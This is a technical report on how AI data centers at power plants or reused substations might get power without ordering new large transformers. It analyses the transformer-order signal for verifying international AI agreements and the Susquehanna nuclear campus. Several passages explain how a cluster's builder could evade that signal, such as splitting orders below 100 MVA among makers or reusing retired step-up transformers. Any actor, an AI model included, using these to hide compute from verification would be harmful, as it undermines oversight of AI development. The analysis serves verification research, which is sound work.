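# Data centers at power plants and reused substations: how much computing needs no new large transformer?

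## How power reaches a computing cluster, and why transformer orders could reveal one

An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips at one site, wired together to work on the same jobs. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, put the largest existing data centers at hundreds of megawatts and some announced projects at gigawatts. Electricity in such amounts usually travels at high voltage, which no chip can use, so a transformer has to lower the voltage first. The biggest units, large power transformers, are commonly rated at 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more. Few factories make them, usually to order, and buyers wait years. If an outside observer, such as an inspector under an international AI agreement, could see those orders, this evidence, called the transformer signal, might reveal a large cluster well before it runs.

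Some clusters may not need a new large transformer. A data center can connect to the equipment of an existing power plant. It can also take over a closed factory's substation, the yard of transformers, breakers and busbars where voltage changes and operators switch circuits. Transformer orders might not reveal a cluster that uses existing transformers, so it matters how much computing those transformers could power.

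### From generator to chip

A generator produces electricity at a modest voltage: 13 to 19 kilovolts (kV) for the gas turbines that Newkirk and colleagues model, and somewhat more for the big machines in nuclear plants. A step-up transformer then raises it to the voltage of the transmission grid. The purpose is to reduce the heat lost in the wires. In a three-phase circuit, the kind that large grids use,

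current = power / (√3 × voltage × power factor),

and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, the same wire carrying the same power loses a hundredth as much. The power factor is the ratio of useful power to the volt-amperes that the equipment must carry, and in a data center it lies close to one.

At the far end of the line, a step-down transformer lowers the voltage for distribution by cable around the site, to 34.5 kV in the designs of Newkirk and colleagues. Much smaller transformers at the data halls lower it to 480 volts. Power supplies in or near the servers convert alternating current to direct current, and converters beside each chip reduce the voltage to about one volt.

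| Stage | Typical US voltage | Main equipment | Current for 480 MW, at a power factor of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator terminals | 13–25 kV | Generator, step-up transformer | 14,600 A at 19 kV |
| Transmission | 115–765 kV | Lines, high-voltage breakers, step-down transformer | 1,200 A at 230 kV |
| Medium-voltage distribution | 13.8–34.5 kV | Switchgear, cables, small transformers | 8,000 A at 34.5 kV |
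| Low voltage in the data hall | 480 V | Switchboards, backup batteries, server power supplies | 577,000 A at 480 V |
| Chip | About 1 V, direct current | Converters on the circuit board | No common circuit |

A 480 MW site splits its medium-voltage supply over many feeders because no single cable circuit carries 8,000 amperes. At 480 volts the current is so large that the last transformers must be close to the servers and each supply a small block of load. Newkirk and colleagues assume blocks of roughly 2 MW, which would mean about 240 blocks at a 480 MW site. A new data hall needs this small equipment even if its owner inherits a high-voltage yard, because the old equipment can replace only the large transformers upstream.

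A site can also leave out the transmission stage. In the off-grid gas plants that Newkirk and colleagues model, a transformer raises the turbine's output directly to 34.5 kV, and cables carry the power to the data halls. That design has no transmission line or high-voltage step-down transformer, but it still needs a transformer between the generator and the cables, which must be large if the turbine is large enough.

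### What an order could tell an observer

Manufacturers usually design each large power transformer for particular voltages and a particular load, so the order contains technical details about the site. pv magazine (2026) reported in May that analysts at the consultancy PwC put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. *Bridging the Gap for Powering Data Centers* (Enriquez-Contreras, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where participants complained that developers build data centers faster than anyone can procure large transformers. A developer who needs one therefore has to order it near the start. An article in Fortune (2026) about procurement at Hitachi Energy, a transformer maker, reports that buyers used to wait until the electrical and civil designs were firm, but that this sequence no longer fits the market. A developer could therefore place an order before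 laying the foundations, or even before making the final choice of site, in which case the order would reveal less about the location.

NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report from an advisory council on US infrastructure, describes the party that orders a transformer as an electric utility or a generation developer, and such firms are easy to find. But a utility that orders a unit for a data center customer may put only its own name on the order. The maker may also be abroad. *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*, from E&E News, cites an estimate that imports would supply 80 percent of large US units. To identify the data center, an observer would need the maker's records and some way to connect the utility's order with its customer.

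Industry analysts already draw conclusions from equipment orders. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows data center construction, treats missing orders for slow-to-deliver equipment as one sign that an announced multi-gigawatt project is still at an early stage. Reuse would make this inference unreliable, because a developer with a working substation could be only months from switching on without having placed a large order.

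Proposals for verifying international AI agreements include methods similar to tracking transformer orders, but they don't describe that method explicitly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests that monitoring energy use could expose undeclared data centers, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests surveillance of power grids and off-grid generation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes using the statements and private documents of data center suppliers, because a data center has many specialized components besides its chips, but it does not single out transformers in that passage. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight such proposals without giving equipment orders their own category, and mentions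 sales records only in passing. The case for using transformer orders to find clusters therefore rests mostly on how the equipment market works, and less on any demonstration that someone has found a cluster this way.

### Where a site connects, and how much it can take

The point of interconnection is where a plant's or a customer's equipment joins the public grid. A co-located data center is built beside a power plant and connects to the plant's own equipment or to the grid at the same point. *Advanced Nuclear Technology* (2025), a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to pairing data centers with nuclear plants, gives about 5 miles (8 km) as the practical limit for such a connection.

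A data center behind the meter connects on the power plant's side of the point of interconnection, before the meter that measures what the plant sends to the grid. A data center in front of the meter gets its power through the public grid as a metered customer, even if the power plant is next door. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) lists off-grid supply as a separate class, and EPRI uses "direct connection" for a plant that feeds only the data center.

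These terms describe metering and grid ties, but they don't specify the voltage at which the data center takes its power. That voltage determines whether it needs a step-down transformer. The EPRI guide's example of a fault behind the meter is a data center whose main transformer goes offline, so EPRI evidently expects such a site to have one.

Two quantities limit what an existing site can do for a cluster. Interconnection capacity is the power that the site has permission to exchange with the grid. Usable transformer capacity is the power that installed, working transformers can deliver at a voltage the data center can use. They can be far apart. Suppose the owner of a closed smelter kept a 400 MW grid connection and sold the transformers for scrap: the interconnection capacity is 400 MW and the usable transformer capacity is zero. For a site that draws from the grid,

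power without a new large transformer = the smaller of interconnection capacity and (usable MVA × power factor).

Manufacturers rate transformers in MVA, so converting a load in MW to MVA requires dividing by the power factor. At a power factor of 0.95, a load of 480 MW needs about 505 MVA of transformer capacity.

Keeping spare equipment reduces usable capacity further. Under the N-1 design rule, a site must keep running at full load after losing any one major component. If it has n equal transformers, the remaining n − 1 must carry the full load, so each must be rated for at least the load divided by n − 1. A 505 MVA load therefore needs two transformers of 505 MVA, three of 253 MVA or seven of about 85 MVA. Under the same rule, an old yard with two 300 MVA transformers can supply only 300 MVA, or 285 MW.

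An operator who accepted the risk of a long outage could load both transformers in that yard and get twice the power, but it's not clear how many would. Newkirk and colleagues found that for solar-powered training clusters, availability above 99.9 percent cost more than the extra computing was worth at every location they examined, which suggests some tolerance for interruptions. But their result concerns a few lost hours spread over a year. A failed large transformer could take half the cluster down until a replacement arrives, which may take years.

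### What "no new order" can mean

The phrase can cover three situations, and they leave different traces.

The site may reuse large transformers that served a generator or a factory for years, with the cluster's operator taking them over in place. No manufacturer would then have a recent order for a large unit, so such orders would not reveal the cluster. The operator would still make other purchases, including small transformers for a couple of hundred low-voltage blocks if the site is as large as 480 MW.

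Another owner may have ordered the equipment years earlier. For example, a company might buy transformers for a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, change its plans, and sell the site or just the transformers to the cluster's operator. If the wait is four years, a transformer that arrives in late 2026 was ordered in late 2022. The maker still has a record of the order, but it lists the original buyer and purpose. An observer who checks only recent orders from data center companies will therefore miss the cluster, but tracing every large transformer to its final location gives a fair chance of finding it.

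Third, the operator could order only smaller transformers. Seven units of 85 MVA would carry the 480 MW load under N-1, and each falls below the common 100 MVA line for a large power transformer, so a search for large units would miss them. The maker would still have an order for seven matching high-voltage units, possibly for one address, which ought to look odd to anyone who searches below that line. But ordinary substations and factories also use transformers of that size, so an observer who lowered the threshold would have many more orders to check. A careful buyer could also split the purchase among several makers.

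Of these cases, only the use of old equipment already in place removes the transformer order altogether. An observer can still see an inherited order if their records go back far enough, and a batch of smaller units if their size threshold is low enough. Counting all of these cases as hidden would therefore overstate how much computing an observer would miss by tracking transformer orders.

### From megawatts to accelerators

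An accelerator is a chip specialized for AI calculations, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). The number that a site can power is

accelerators = site kilowatts / (overhead ratio × kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the server).

The overhead ratio, which engineers call power usage effectiveness, is the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. The rest of the power goes to cooling, lighting and losses in distribution. EPRI gives 1.2 to 1.4 as typical and notes that Microsoft reported 1.12 for its own data centers.

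Newkirk and colleagues base their estimate of chip power on a server with eight H100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The server draws 7.3 kW on average and 8.5 kW at most, including memory and interconnect. Transformers have to carry the peak, which is 8.5 / 8, or 1.06 kW per GPU. At that rate, the servers for 100,000 GPUs need 106 MW. Newkirk and colleagues then add cooling and other overhead for near-worst conditions over the year, plus a 5 percent margin, which brings the design load to about 131 MW, or 1.23 times the server load.

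Take 480 MW, the load at issue in the dispute over Amazon's data center beside Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. With the unrounded figures,

480,000 / (1.233 × 1.0625) ≈ 366,000 accelerators.

Across EPRI's typical range for the overhead ratio, the site could run between about 323,000 H100s (at a ratio of 1.4) and 376,000 (at 1.2). Scher and Thiergart estimate from Nvidia's datasheet that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, which gives nearly the same count as the design load. Koopmanschap and Barten round to 10 MW for 10,000 H100s. At that rate the same site could run 480,000, but the rate includes no power for cooling, so the count is too high for sizing a transformer.

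Accelerators released after the H100 generally draw more power each. At an assumed 2 kW per accelerator, the 480 MW site would hold about 195,000. It would still do more computing than it would with H100s, because performance per watt has been rising. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that it grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that pace, chips three years newer would do roughly four times the computing for the same power, and an operator who kept within the site's megawatts could install them without ordering another large transformer.

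## Circuit analysis: which transformers a data center at a power plant still needs

A large power plant has hundreds of MVA of transformer capacity or more, but nearly all of it raises voltage for export to the grid. Whether a data center can use any of that capacity depends on where it connects to the plant's circuit. Klein (2025), in *Summary of hydrogen plant implementation guidelines*, a set of EPRI slides on attaching large loads to nuclear plants, shows the usual layout. Enclosed conductors, called the isolated-phase bus, run from the generator to the step-up transformer. Smaller auxiliary transformers branch off to power the plant's own pumps, fans and controls. A high-voltage line runs from the step-up transformer to the switchyard, where the plant connects to the grid. A new load can connect at the generator's terminals, on the line to the switchyard, at the auxiliary supply or in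 the switchyard.

### Current, fault current and distance

The voltage at the connection sets the current that the equipment must carry. For 300 MW at a power factor of 0.95 and 22 kV, the three-phase formula gives

I = P / (√3 × V × power factor) = 300,000,000 / (1.732 × 22,000 × 0.95) ≈ 8,300 A.

| Voltage | Where it occurs | Current for 300 MW | Parallel sets of cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8 kV | Auxiliary supply, switchgear near data halls | 13,200 A | 19 |
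| 22 kV | Terminals of a large generator | 8,300 A | 12 |
| 34.5 kV | Distribution around a data center site | 5,300 A | 8 |
| 69 kV | Regional lines | 2,640 A | 4 |
| 230 kV | Transmission lines | 790 A | 2 |

The last column assumes that one set of three large underground cables carries 700 A. Twelve sets at 22 kV would be 36 cables. If each has a resistance of 0.04 ohm per kilometer, they lose about 0.7 MW per kilometer, or 0.2 percent of the load, which is tolerable for a short link. A link of 8 km, which EPRI gives as a practical limit, would need 288 km of cable and lose 5.5 MW. At 230 kV, an overhead line with one conductor per phase can carry the whole load.

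Breakers are a tighter constraint than cables. *Preconceptual Designs of Coupled Power Delivery between a 4-Loop PWR* (Westover, Boardman and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed public designs for a load of this size at a nuclear plant. It connects a 1,200 MW reactor to hydrogen plants of 100 and 500 MW, which split water with direct current and, like data centers, draw large and fairly steady loads. The designs' standard medium-voltage switchgear is rated for 3,000 A, which at 13.8 kV is 72 MVA, or 68 MW at a power factor of 0.95. At 22 kV the same current gives 109 MW, so a 300 MW load would need three lineups of switchgear.

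A breaker must also interrupt the current that flows in a short circuit, the fault current. During a fault only the impedance of the generators, transformers and lines upstream holds the current down. For a short circuit just beyond a transformer,

fault current ≈ rated current / impedance,

with the impedance as a fraction of the transformer's rating. In the 500 MW design, each main transformer has an impedance of 9 percent on a base of 190 MVA. At 34.5 kV its rated current on that base is 3,180 A, so the fault current is at most about 35,000 A, or 35 kA. The breakers downstream can interrupt 40 kA. The step-down transformer therefore does two jobs, and a designer who leaves it out has to limit the fault current some other way.

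### At the generator's terminals

A data center that takes its power from the isolated-phase bus bypasses the step-up transformer and in principle needs no high-voltage transformer of its own. Westover and colleagues considered and rejected this connection for a hydrogen plant 0.5 km away. The tap is expensive, and short-circuit levels at the bus typically exceed 100 kA, so it would need a specially designed generator breaker. They also found it impractical to extend the bus to the plant. An ordinary cable or overhead line could cover the distance only with current-limiting reactors (coils that add impedance) or a transformer in between.

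Some of these objections are weaker for a data center. The 0.5 km separation came from an analysis of a large hydrogen explosion, a hazard that servers don't pose, although equipment layout was expected to keep even a smaller hydrogen plant about 250 m away. The cable calculation shows that losses over such distances are small. The fault current is still a problem. If the designer limits it with a transformer, a 300 MW load needs 316 MVA of new transformer capacity, in one large unit or several below 100 MVA. With reactors instead, the load needs only the small transformers at the data halls, made for an input of 22 kV rather than the usual 34.5 kV.

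The generator's output limits the available power while the plant runs. When the generator stops, the grid can supply the load only by sending power backward through the step-up transformer, and the plant needs a breaker or switch to disconnect the generator first. According to a note in Klein's diagram, some sites have no generator breaker.

### On the high-voltage side of the step-up transformer

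Westover and colleagues preferred to tap the 345 kV line between the step-up transformer and the switchyard. Their branch has a breaker, disconnect switches and a 0.5 km line on towers. At this voltage, even the larger plant's 600 MVA corresponds to a current of only about 1,000 A, which ordinary high-voltage equipment can easily carry.

If a load takes power after the plant's step-up transformer, it has to step the voltage back down. The 500 MW hydrogen plant needs two new 306 MVA transformers to go from 345 kV to 34.5 kV, followed by nine 70 MVA units to reach 13.8 kV. The 100 MW version uses a single 140 MVA transformer with two output windings, because the current from one winding at 13.8 kV would exceed the switchgear's 3,000 A limit. Two ordinary transformers of about 70 MVA each could replace it, and neither would count as a large power transformer under the 100 MVA convention.

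The electrical connection to the nuclear plant is cheap by comparison, at about $4 million for the 500 MW design. This is the study's total minus the cost of the steam equipment. It excludes the step-down transformers, which the study counts as part of the hydrogen plant.

Space near the step-up transformer, the rating of the line, and the plant's protection system all limit what this connection can deliver. The existing relays compare the current entering a stretch of circuit with the current leaving it, and they trip the plant if the two differ. A new branch in that stretch looks like a fault unless engineers add its current to the comparison, and at some plants they would have to replace the relays. If the reactor shuts down, the data center can still draw from the grid through the switchyard if it has permission.

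### From the plant's auxiliary supply

A power plant's auxiliary transformers already step power down to a voltage that a data center can use. Power Magazine describes a hydrogen project that draws power this way at a nuclear station. The generator produces power at about 25,000 volts, and a transformer lowers it to about 13,800 volts for the station's own equipment. The project's engineers ran a cable across the site to connect an electrolyzer to the 13,800-volt bus, and they needed no new high-voltage transformer.

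Connecting through the plant's auxiliary transformers avoids ordering a new large transformer, but only for small loads. Engineers size auxiliary transformers for the plant's own consumption, typically a few percent of its output. If a 1,200 MW plant has 60 MW of auxiliary capacity and can spare a fifth of it, those 12 MW would power about 9,000 H100s, at the 1.31 kW each implied by the 480 MW example. A nuclear plant may have less to spare, because its transformers must keep enough capacity for startup and emergencies, when the plant's demand differs from normal.

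A retired plant no longer needs most of this capacity. The full 60 MW would power about 46,000 H100s. Some auxiliary transformers draw power from the generator bus, so grid power can reach them only by flowing backward through the step-up transformer. Others connect directly to the high-voltage side. The NRC, the US nuclear safety regulator, describes a plant design, the US-APWR, in which one of two lines from the switchyard feeds reserve auxiliary transformers directly. These transformers already step the voltage down, so a new owner could use them unchanged if they are in good condition.

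### A separate feed from the switchyard

A data center can also take its own line from the switchyard, where it draws on every connected generator and grid line, so it doesn't depend on one reactor or on a tap close to that reactor's transformer. The switchyard needs a free position for a new breaker, and the site can draw only as much power as the yard's conductors and lines can carry and the grid operator allows.

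The transformer requirement is the same as for the high-voltage tap. A layout by the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy (2025) for a 500 MW hydrogen plant beside a reactor includes a new high-voltage switchyard for the load. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (Dhakal, Chamana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest data center campuses typically connect at transmission voltage through dedicated substations. The developers at Susquehanna also built substations. An existing yard saves the developer building a long transmission line, but it supplies usable transformer capacity only if it already contains step-down transformers that are not fully loaded.

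For a 300 MW data center built to the N-1 rule, the connections compare as follows.

| Connection | Existing transformer in use | New large transformers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's terminals | None while the generator runs | None with reactors and 22 kV distribution | Fault current |
| High-voltage side of the step-up transformer | Step-up transformer | Two of 316 MVA or three of 158 MVA | Line rating, space, relays |
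| Auxiliary supply | Auxiliary transformers | None | Too small for 300 MW |
| Feed from the switchyard | Step-up transformers of the running units | Two of 316 MVA or three of 158 MVA | Breaker positions, grid permission |

A designer could replace the large units in the table with more transformers, each rated below 100 MVA. Five 80 MVA transformers would carry 300 MW with one out of service.

### How much spare capacity a 480 MW site needs

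The 480 MW Susquehanna load requires 505 MVA, which four 150 MVA transformers can supply while all of them work, since together they provide 600 MVA. If one fails, the remaining three provide 450 MVA, which supports 427 MW. With a fifth transformer, the site still has 600 MVA after one fails, so it meets the N-1 rule.

The fifth unit protects only about 53 MW, or 11 percent of the load, so an operator who can switch off that much computing during a failure could do without it. Westover and colleagues accept a larger loss in the 500 MW hydrogen design, where two 306 MVA transformers together carry 600 MVA and the failure of one halves the supply.

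A transformer's rating also depends on its cooling. The 306 MVA units in that design carry 190 MVA with natural air cooling, 253 MVA with the first stage of fans and 306 MVA with all the fans running. A buyer who counts an old 150 MVA transformer toward a cluster therefore has to check whether 150 MVA is its top rating and whether the fans still work.

Fault current makes it harder for transformers to share load. A 150 MVA transformer with an impedance of 10 percent can feed about 25 kA into a short circuit at 34.5 kV. Two on a common bus can feed about 50 kA, more than a 40 kA breaker can interrupt. The five transformers would therefore need separate bus sections, each carrying 101 MVA, with switches that divide a failed unit's load among the other four, raising each to 126 MVA. An old yard with enough transformers for N-1 may still need new switchgear before it can transfer load this way.

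### Running a retired plant's step-up transformer in reverse

A transformer can pass power in either direction. The NRC notes that a few plants isolate the generator after a trip and draw grid power backward through the step-up transformer to run their auxiliary equipment. The US-APWR uses the same path during startup and shutdown. Auxiliary loads are a small share of the transformer's rating, however, so these examples don't show that it can carry hundreds of megawatts in reverse. That conclusion depends on the physics and on a check of the particular unit.

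A retired plant with a 600 MVA step-up transformer between 22 kV and a 345 kV grid would have enough capacity for the 480 MW data center, but it would deliver power at about 22 kV, which is not a common distribution voltage in US data centers. The operator could order data hall transformers for that voltage or add transformers from 22 kV to 34.5 kV. Seven units of about 85 MVA would meet the N-1 rule. More factories can make these medium-voltage units, and each is below the 100 MVA threshold.

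The output voltage may also be too low. Manufacturers often wind a step-up transformer for slightly more than the grid's nominal voltage, to make up for the voltage drop inside it when the plant exports power. If this one is wound for 362 kV, a 345 kV grid produces only 21 kV on the low-voltage side with no load. If the transformer's impedance is 12 percent, the data center's load lowers that to about 20.2 kV, 8 percent below nominal.

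Taps can correct part of the difference by changing the number of turns in use, commonly in steps of 2.5 percent up to 5 percent either way. At the lowest setting, the loaded output rises to about 21.3 kV, which the smaller transformers downstream can accommodate with their own taps. Many tap changers work only with the transformer switched off, so they can't follow hourly changes in the grid's voltage. Westover and colleagues found this kind adequate for their step-down transformers if the transmission voltage stays within about 2.5 percent of its target. They recommended one that works under load where the voltage varies more, or where the hydrogen plant runs while the reactor is down. At a retired plant, the generator is always down and can't help hold the voltage, so the operator may need capacitors or other voltage control.

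Protection would probably take the most work. With an impedance of 12 percent, the 600 MVA transformer could feed up to 131 kA into a fault at 22 kV. Five feeders of about 96 MW, each with a 0.25-ohm reactor, would limit the fault current at their breakers to about 37 kA. At full load, the reactors would lower the voltage by a little under 2 percent. The short bus between the transformer and the reactors would still be exposed to the full fault current, so the operator would have to keep the plant's heavy enclosed conductors or install something equally strong.

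The step-up transformer is also grounded on the wrong side for supplying a data center. Step-up transformers usually have a grounded neutral on the grid side and none on the generator side, where the generator's own neutral provides the ground connection. Without the generator, a single conductor touching ground at 22 kV causes only a small current, which ordinary relays can miss, while the voltage on the other two phases rises by a factor of 1.73. A small grounding transformer solves this. The transformers in the hydrogen design avoid the problem because their grounded neutral is on the load side.

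The direction of power flow doesn't affect heating, so the transformer can carry its full rating in reverse if its cooling works. At a closed plant, the cooling fans and pumps may have lost their auxiliary power supply. Computer loads may also heat the transformer more than a generator did, because they distort the current waveform, which Dhakal and colleagues link to lower usable transformer ratings.

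Whether reuse is worthwhile depends on the transformer's condition. Its paper insulation ages with heat and moisture, and new oil doesn't restore it. Before relying on an old transformer, an engineer would test the oil for gases and water, measure the windings and insulation, and inspect the bushings and tap changer. A transformer from a plant that ran only at peak hours may have more life left than one that carried full load for forty years. A single step-up transformer has no backup. A closed plant with three 300 MVA transformers is a better candidate because if one fails, the other two can carry the full 480 MW.

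A retired step-up transformer can therefore replace a new large transformer, but the project still needs new switchgear, reactors, grounding and many small transformers. The savings are greatest when the data halls are close enough to take power at generator voltage. If the operator wants a conventional 34.5 kV system, the project still needs hundreds of MVA of new medium-voltage transformers.

### EPRI's connection types and the sudden loss of load

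The EPRI guide covers behind-the-meter, direct and typical grid connections. In a typical grid connection, the data center buys power from the public network and doesn't need to be near a particular plant. A plant with a data center behind the meter can still send surplus power to the grid, but a plant with a direct connection has no link to the grid.

EPRI suggests that a behind-the-meter connection to an existing nuclear plant could be the fastest way for a data center to get power, mainly because it avoids long new transmission lines. But if the connection is at high voltage, the data center needs the same transformers as it would elsewhere, so a developer with land and a reactor owner willing to sell power may still have to wait for a transformer.

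The guide mainly warns about a data center that suddenly stops drawing power, for instance because its main transformer fails. The generator then produces more power than its load can take, and if the grid doesn't absorb the surplus, the reactor may shut down automatically (a trip). EPRI cites training documents from the reactor maker Westinghouse in which losing more than 50 percent of the load causes a trip. EPRI's own requirements for newer light water reactors call for them to survive a complete loss of load. Plants are designed to handle a set number of trips over their lifetime, and each trip also takes a large generator off the grid.

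At a 1,200 MW reactor, a 480 MW data center is 40 percent of the output, which is below the Westinghouse threshold even if the grid absorbs none of the surplus. A 700 MW data center would exceed it. The threshold varies by design, so these comparisons may not hold for a particular plant.

Simulations by Westover and colleagues are more reassuring, because their generator stays connected to a strong grid. When a 105 MW hydrogen load disconnected, the generator sped up by less than 0.02 percent, the grid voltage rose by less than 0.5 percent, and the disturbance died away within 10 seconds. If a short circuit on the line caused the loss, the relays had to clear the fault within 0.2 seconds to keep the generator stable. In further runs, even a load equal to the generator's full rating did not make it unstable. But Westover and colleagues used typical data for the plant and grid, and assumed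 that the surplus power would flow into the transmission system. A plant with a weak grid connection would need its own study. Klein says that engineers must design the system so that a load rejection doesn't trip the reactor.

A data center can drop its load even when all its transformers are working. Dhakal and colleagues explain that its demand can change sharply when a voltage disturbance reaches the thresholds of its power electronics or backup systems, and that two sites with the same peak demand can behave very differently. Spare transformers don't prevent these drops, but they help with equipment failures. Westover and colleagues suggest dividing a load close in size to the generator's rating among separate lines and transformers, so that one fault removes only part of the demand. Protecting the reactor is therefore a reason to install more transformers than the load alone requires.

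A direct connection makes all of these problems harder. With no grid to absorb a surplus or cover a shortage, the reactor must follow the data center's demand, and it loses its entire load if the data center disconnects. The data center loses power whenever the reactor trips or shuts down for refueling. Most nuclear plant operators also prefer an outside source of power for the plant's own equipment during a shutdown. EPRI concludes that a direct connection to a single unit is not the best choice, and that most developers would want several units or a grid connection. A grid connection large enough to power the data center during a refueling outage requires as much step-down capacity as a site supplied entirely by the grid.

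### Generating at medium voltage on site

A new plant built for the data center can avoid high voltage. Gas engines and small gas turbines commonly generate at 13.8 kV, and the site can distribute power at that voltage to the data halls without a transformer. One 3,000 A bus at 13.8 kV carries 68 MW, enough for about 52,000 H100s. Five 17 MW engines could supply that load even with one out of service. Eight such blocks would cover 480 MW without a large transformer on the site.

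The blocks cannot all share one bus because the fault current would be too high. A 70 MVA generator with an internal impedance of 15 percent feeds about 20 kA into a short circuit at 13.8 kV, so two on one bus come close to the 40 kA limit and eight would far exceed it. Each block therefore needs its own spare generator or a link to its neighbors through current-limiting reactors. The data network can still join the blocks for a single computing job, but a training run that uses all of them stops if one block loses power, unless the software can continue on the rest.

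Larger sites can collect power at 34.5 kV, as in the off-grid designs by Newkirk and colleagues, with a transformer for each turbine. Generators often have a rated power factor of about 0.85, so a turbine of up to 85 MW needs a transformer no larger than 100 MVA. A 250 MW turbine needs one of about 294 MVA, which is a large power transformer even though its output is only medium voltage. The need for a large transformer depends on the size of each turbine rather than the site's total output, so a gigawatt site with only small turbines could need none.

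A data center with a backup connection to the grid can still need a new large transformer. Enriquez-Contreras and colleagues describe a workshop where participants saw combining on-site generation, storage and grid supply as a near-term way to reduce delays. Their paper lists grid imports during maintenance among the cases that need study. A site that wants 300 MW from a 230 kV line during maintenance needs 316 MVA of step-down capacity, even if it uses the line for only a few weeks a year. If it needs only 90 MW of backup, a single transformer of about 95 MVA is enough.

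## The Susquehanna record: what the nuclear plant's data center needed

The data center beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania connected on the high-voltage side of the plant's step-up transformers. Based on the circuit analysis, a load connected there should need its own step-down transformers. The plant has two reactors of about 1,260 MW each, with Unit 1 feeding a 230 kV switchyard and Unit 2 a 500 kV one. Talen Energy, a wholesale power seller, owns 90 percent of the plant, and the local utility, PPL Electric Utilities, owns the switchyards. PJM Interconnection operates the grid across 13 states and the District of Columbia. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve any connection agreement that departs from PJM's standard form.

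### The order of October 2021

The first public record of the project was an agreement to study changes at the plant, which PJM filed with FERC on April 22, 2021, according to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024). The filing, made six months before Talen announced a supplier, disclosed that the owner planned to connect the reactors to large data centers behind the meter.

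That announcement came on October 25, 2021. Power Magazine's *Linxon wins substation order for data center in Pennsylvania* (2021) reported that Talen had chosen Linxon, a joint venture of Hitachi Energy and the engineering company SNC-Lavalin, to build three substations on undeveloped land near the plant. Data Center Dynamics lists one at 500/69 kV and two at 230/69 kV. The substations would first supply a 200 MW bitcoin mine and a 48 MW general-purpose data center, both projects of Talen's Cumulus subsidiaries.

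A substation that steps 500 kV down to 69 kV must contain transformers. Linxon's contract covered design and procurement through commissioning and used Hitachi Energy's products, so it probably included the transformers. The announcement gives neither their number nor their ratings, but World Nuclear News' *Nuclear-powered data campus makes progress* reported that the substation for the first mine and data center could grow to 300 MW. Under the N-1 rule, a load of that size needs large power transformers unless the buyer splits it among at least five smaller ones. The 500 kV substation very likely needed large units, because manufacturers rarely build small transformers for that voltage.

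Talen, Linxon and Hitachi Energy had records of the order, and the press release made it public. But nothing in it pointed to AI. The buyer was a power company, bitcoin accounted for about 80 percent of the planned load, and Amazon did not buy the campus until March 2024, 28 months later. An observer listing every new load above 200 MW, whatever its purpose, would still have known the location, voltages and supplier from the start.

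World Nuclear News reported that a second Talen contractor, GSE Solutions, designed the connection between the new lines and the 230 kV and 500 kV lines that served the plant's switchyards. The work included protective relays that had to coordinate with those of the reactors, the grid and the new substations. Westover and colleagues expected a tap in this position to need such relay work. PPL Electric Utilities (2025) later confirmed in a filing to the state regulator that the data centers had tapped the "generator lead lines", which run from each reactor's step-up transformer to its switchyard.

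The plant's transformers raised the power to 230 or 500 kV, and Talen's new transformers lowered it to 69 kV, so co-location saved no step-down capacity. Another stage of transformers then has to lower the voltage from 69 kV to a distribution level, and many of those units are probably smaller than 100 MVA.

### Four substations and 960 MW

Talen announced the sale of the campus on March 4, 2024. Talen Energy (2024) described the buyer only as "a major cloud service provider", but Data Center Frontier's *AWS Eyes 960 MW for Newly Acquired Nuclear Power Data Center* reported that an investor presentation named Amazon Web Services. Amazon paid $650 million. Its minimum power purchases would rise in steps of 120 MW, with a one-time option to stop at 480 MW.

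Both Data Center Frontier and World Nuclear News' *Talen sells carbon-free data centre to Amazon cloud company* reported four substations at the campus, one more than Linxon's order, with potential for 960 MW of redundant capacity. The extra one may be a 230/34 kV substation in PPL's filing. PPL describes it as part of the existing arrangement in one passage and as new elsewhere. "New" fits better, because PPL did not plan to finish the line to it until April 2028. PPL also lists only one 230/69 kV substation, perhaps because it counts Linxon's two as one. If this reading is right, the 960 MW included the capacity of a substation that had not yet been built.

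Even without that complication, much of the 960 MW was still only planned. World Nuclear News attributed 200 MW of it to the bitcoin mine and reported that another 240 MW, for data centers, would be ready during 2024. If those amounts don't overlap, the campus would have had about 440 MW of redundant capacity by the end of that year. Data Center Frontier put the mine's share at up to 300 MW but also reported that an extra 50 MW would double the mine's demand, which implies that the mine was using about 50 MW. The 200 MW and 300 MW figures therefore look like capacity reserved for the mine, not what it was using.

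"Redundant" presumably means that the substations meet the N-1 rule. At a power factor of 0.95, 960 MW is 1,011 MVA, or 253 MVA per substation if divided equally among four. Each substation would then need two transformers of 253 MVA or three of 126 MVA. Keeping every unit below 100 MVA would take four of about 84 MVA at each substation, or sixteen in all. The full campus needed far more transformer capacity than its first 248 MW of load did.

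### What the grid agreements allowed

In February 2023 PJM filed an agreement that let the plant supply up to 150 MW of co-located load behind each reactor, 300 MW in total. Nobody objected, and FERC accepted it in March. The plant had to give up a matching amount of the capacity rights that let it sell power to the grid, and to install protection to keep grid power from reaching the data center.

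In February 2024, shortly before the sale to Amazon, PJM filed a revision that cut the plant's capacity rights by 13 MW at each reactor for performance reasons, and by another 148 MW at Unit 1 because of co-located load. This reduced Unit 1's rights from 1,260 MW to 1,099 MW. A reader of the filing could have estimated how much load was, or soon would be, connected behind the reactor without seeing any equipment order.

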